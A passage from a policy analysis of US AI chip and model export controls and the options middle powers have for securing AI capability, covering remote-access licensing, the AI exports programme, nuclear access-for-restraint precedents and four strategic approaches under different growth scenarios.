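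The new rule also closes a gap in the chip controls on China. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips without a licence, but they could rent them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an arms embargo, computing power above a threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the units of American export law, and it equals about 760 H100s. SK Telecom used up to twice that many chips of similar speed, so a modest national training run would exceed the threshold.

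Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, because the US government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) links the rule to wider worry about diversion, including reports that Megaspeed arranged $12 billion of Nvidia chip deals and that some of the chips may have reached China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, so a Singaporean developer has to wait for a licence to import chips that an American cloud company in Singapore can import without one.

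The rule also deletes the framework's control on model weights, so American export law no longer has a category for them, five months after the June order treated access to a model as an export. Foreign buyers therefore have fewer written rules to rely on, and their access is no more secure.

Washington has meanwhile promoted exports. A July 2025 presidential order told the Commerce Department to sell complete packages of American AI and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology, and the department launched the programme that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the department chose the first 33 groups for the programme, now called the American SI Exports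 Program because the government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its documents.

Each group had to offer everything from hardware to finished applications. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments, and the chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A second phase, open since 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without a full package.

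Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the programme should serve foreign policy and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme's second phase makes that harder, because a company that already has a foreign buyer can now apply for that one sale. For the buyer, the full packages have the same drawback as Nvidia's ready-made AI factories, because local engineers do not get to put the parts together themselves.

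The Pax Silica alliance had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan and South Korea. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the State Department started a programme under the alliance in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies. That month Reuters saw a draft letter in which the department said that countries could not combine the alliance with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Brookings points out that this wording could cover a joint project among middle powers that has nothing to do with China. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter.

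### Whether denial makes a rival build its own

Critics say that chip controls led China to learn to do without American technology. The controls began in October 2022, and the US government has widened them unevenly since then.

Chinese spending on chipmaking has risen. The state's main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The largest increase came after the controls, but the fund began eight years before them. China already wanted its own chip industry, and the controls probably made that goal more urgent.

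American export controls had a clearer effect on how Chinese laboratories do research. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first American rules by giving it slower links between chips than the H100. To compensate, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 later came close to GPT-5 with far less computation. Chip shortages give engineers a strong reason to look for efficiencies like these, but followers also need less computation because they know which methods work, and distillation may have helped.

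This evidence does not show that the controls failed, because nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have done with all the chips they wanted. China still has far less computing power than the United States. Smuggling and rented data centres let it get around some of the controls, so its record reflects a partial loss of supply in a country with dozens of good laboratories.

The catch-up equation gives a way to judge when denial is likely to fail. Suppose that a country has relied entirely on learning from abroad, closing a share *m* of its gap each year, and that denial cuts this share to *m*′. If the frontier grows at a rate *g* and the country forgets nothing, its own research must now raise its capability each year by

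*g* × (1 − *m*′/*m*)

for it to stay as close to the frontier as before. With a frontier that doubles every year, a country that loses half of its learning needs research worth 50 per cent a year, and one that loses all of it must innovate as fast as the leader. China can plausibly manage the first. Almost no middle power could, so denial would leave most of them further behind and still dependent on somebody.

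Denying a country chips gives it a reason to develop its own models, but also slows the experiments it needs to do so. Denying it finished models gives it the same reason and leaves its laboratories as well equipped as before. When American officials held back F-16 data, Japanese engineers did more of the design themselves. Cutting off models is therefore the kind of denial most likely to encourage a competitor among allies with good engineers. Countries without such engineers would probably switch to Chinese open-weight models, and the United States would lose customers without gaining any safety.

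### Whether generous access buys restraint

Leicht, by contrast, advises exporters to offer terms that middle powers can accept. Otherwise, he argues, some of these countries will try to build frontier models themselves, which would hurt them most but also reduce the exporters' sales.

Good access to foreign models has not stopped governments from paying to develop smaller ones, and national training projects multiplied while American models were on sale almost everywhere. Brookings reports that South Korea had eight models on Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025 and four more in the first half of 2026. No middle power has started a frontier project, but the cost of such a project explains that at least as well as the ease of buying foreign models.

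Some proposals would explicitly exchange access for commitments. The commitments in Stanford FSI's idea of assured access fall well short of a promise not to build frontier models. Those in the draft Pax Silica letter come closer to that promise, but the letter doesn't guarantee supply in return.

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a supplier sharing technology in exchange for limits on its use. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries. In 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty made this a general arrangement, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept international inspection, and may receive civil nuclear technology in return.

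Supplying nuclear technology in return for limits on its use worked best when the buyer needed something expensive from the supplier. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel, which is one route to a bomb. Washington threatened to hold up finance for a power reactor, and Seoul cancelled the plant in 1976. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and it now runs four Korean-built reactors. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had capable scientists and had accepted few checks on how it used the reactor.

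An AI version would be harder to arrange because nobody inspects training runs the way inspectors weigh uranium. Large groups of chips can be counted, though, and the November rule already requires data-centre operators to know who their customers are.

A country that promises not to train its own models gives up more than one that promises not to enrich uranium. Without enrichment, a country can still get all the electricity it wants and store fuel for years. But a country that doesn't train its own models has no replacement if it loses the imported service, and it can't store a model's future answers. The countries most willing to make that promise could never have built a frontier model, so an exporter would gain little from it. The European Union, Japan and South Korea would be giving up something real, but they would be unwise to make the promise without at least getting model weights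 to hold on their own soil. South Korea's experience in the 1970s shows how much pressure a supplier can put on a buyer that depends on it.

### Four approaches for importers

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches. A country can *specialise* in one part of the AI supply chain, *align* with the United States or China, *share* the work with other middle powers, or *hedge* by combining several suppliers with some technology of its own. Chatham House does not estimate how much capability a country would have left after five years under each approach, but the experience of factories, fighters and national models supports a rough estimate.

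| Approach | Example | Likely capability in AI models after five years | Research needed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | The Netherlands, with ASML | Use, plus world-class skill in the chosen niche | Deep research in the niche; a small team to test models |
| Align | The United Arab Emirates | Use, close to the frontier while supply lasts | A team to integrate, monitor and test foreign systems |
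| Share | The European Union | Production below the frontier, if partners pay for regular training runs | A joint laboratory that keeps training, with each country's staff taking part |
| Hedge | Japan, Singapore | Adaptation, with some production | Engineers across many fields, and at least one training team |

A country can specialise successfully within five years only if it already has a strength to build on. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was founded in 1987, and Chatham House admits that nobody knows which firms will hold a similar position in the 2030s. Chatham House advises countries to concentrate on one or two niches, block foreign takeovers of important companies, and use their speciality to bargain for guaranteed access to models.

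It cites Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind for about $500 million as a warning. Britain lost control of a frontier developer but kept the laboratory in London. A country that cannot keep ownership of such a company should at least try to keep its laboratory.

Aligning with one superpower gives a country the best models soonest but leaves it with the least capability if access ends. Chatham House describes this as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to supply, and recommends formal agreements that set out when either side may suspend them. The paper came out four months before the June shutdown tested that bet.

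Its suggestion that an aligned country could work with a leading laboratory to distill large models into small ones deserves more attention. With the developer's permission, this work would give local engineers practice in training models. A government with cheap energy or a large market could ask for it instead of a discount.

Sharing compute between countries could produce the most capability but is the hardest option to organise. In February 2025 the European Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for very large AI data centres. The tender that opened in July 2026 offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven sites, according to Brookings, which blames national rivalry over who hosts, leads and pays. If the partners spread the chips across seven sites and never run a large training job together, they will gain data centres but little new skill. Chatham House compares this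 kind of sharing to Airbus, which worked because the partners built a single aircraft.

Hedging requires the widest range of domestic skills. Governments have to write purchasing rules that keep suppliers interchangeable, make American, European and Chinese products work together, and hold money and alternative contracts in reserve. Even countries that hedge carefully remain exposed. Japan's Noetra project, in which 44 companies and other organisations have invested, plans to train models for robots and industry on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings concludes that this gives Japan leverage but not independent compute. The US now requires a licence to export chips to Singapore, which Chatham House names as a country well suited to hedging.

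Chatham House adds that overemphasizing research can hold back the use of AI. This is a fair warning for countries tempted to put all their specialists into a national model. But the testing teams and modest training runs that most of the four approaches call for are small enough that hospitals, ministries and shipyards can keep adopting foreign models.

### How three possible futures change the advice

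The right choice depends heavily on how fast the frontier moves. The two versions of the catch-up equation show why, for a country that does no research of its own and can close half of its gap in a year:

| Yearly growth of the frontier | If a bigger gap speeds up copying | If a bigger gap makes copying harder |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | Stays 1.8 years behind, at 67 per cent of the frontier | Stays 3.1 years behind, at 50 per cent |
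| 100 per cent (doubling) | Stays 1.6 years behind, at 33 per cent | Falls further behind every year |
| 200 per cent (tripling) | Stays 1.5 years behind, at 20 per cent | Falls further behind, faster |

If progress slows, domestic research becomes a much better investment. Engineers' knowledge would stay current for longer, as South Korea's knowledge of reactors did, and a model that took two years to build would still be worth having. Joint projects would become more attractive, because even a slow one could finish in time to be useful. Exporters would lose leverage, since the chips and weights they had already sold would keep their value. They would then gain most by spreading their products widely. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends that strategy to the United States whether or not progress slows, because it views the competition as a long one over adoption.

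If open weights stay within a few months of the best closed models, hedging is the best choice for most countries. Brookings notes that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model, so money should go to chips for running models and people who can test them. Stanford FSI expects many countries would care less about who leads but would still want the best closed models for a few demanding tasks, such as cyber defence. A group of middle powers could also build what Stanford FSI calls a third stack, based on open models and varied hardware. They would have to agree on common purchasing standards, and Washington might offer some of them separate deals to break up the group. In this scenario, restricting exports of ordinary models would mostly send customers to other suppliers.

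If AI greatly speeds up AI research, aligning with the United States becomes both more valuable and more dangerous. American technology could become central to other countries' economies and security, which in Stanford FSI's view would give Washington unprecedented insight and leverage. A supplier with that advantage would have more reason to keep its newest models at home, and each month of delay would set an importer further back. Energy, minerals and market access would be most useful in negotiations before the gap in capability opened, so a country that expects this future should sign early and insist on chips that its own companies control. Joint projects would struggle to keep up. Europe, for example, took almost a year and a half to get from announcing its AI data centres to opening the tender for them.
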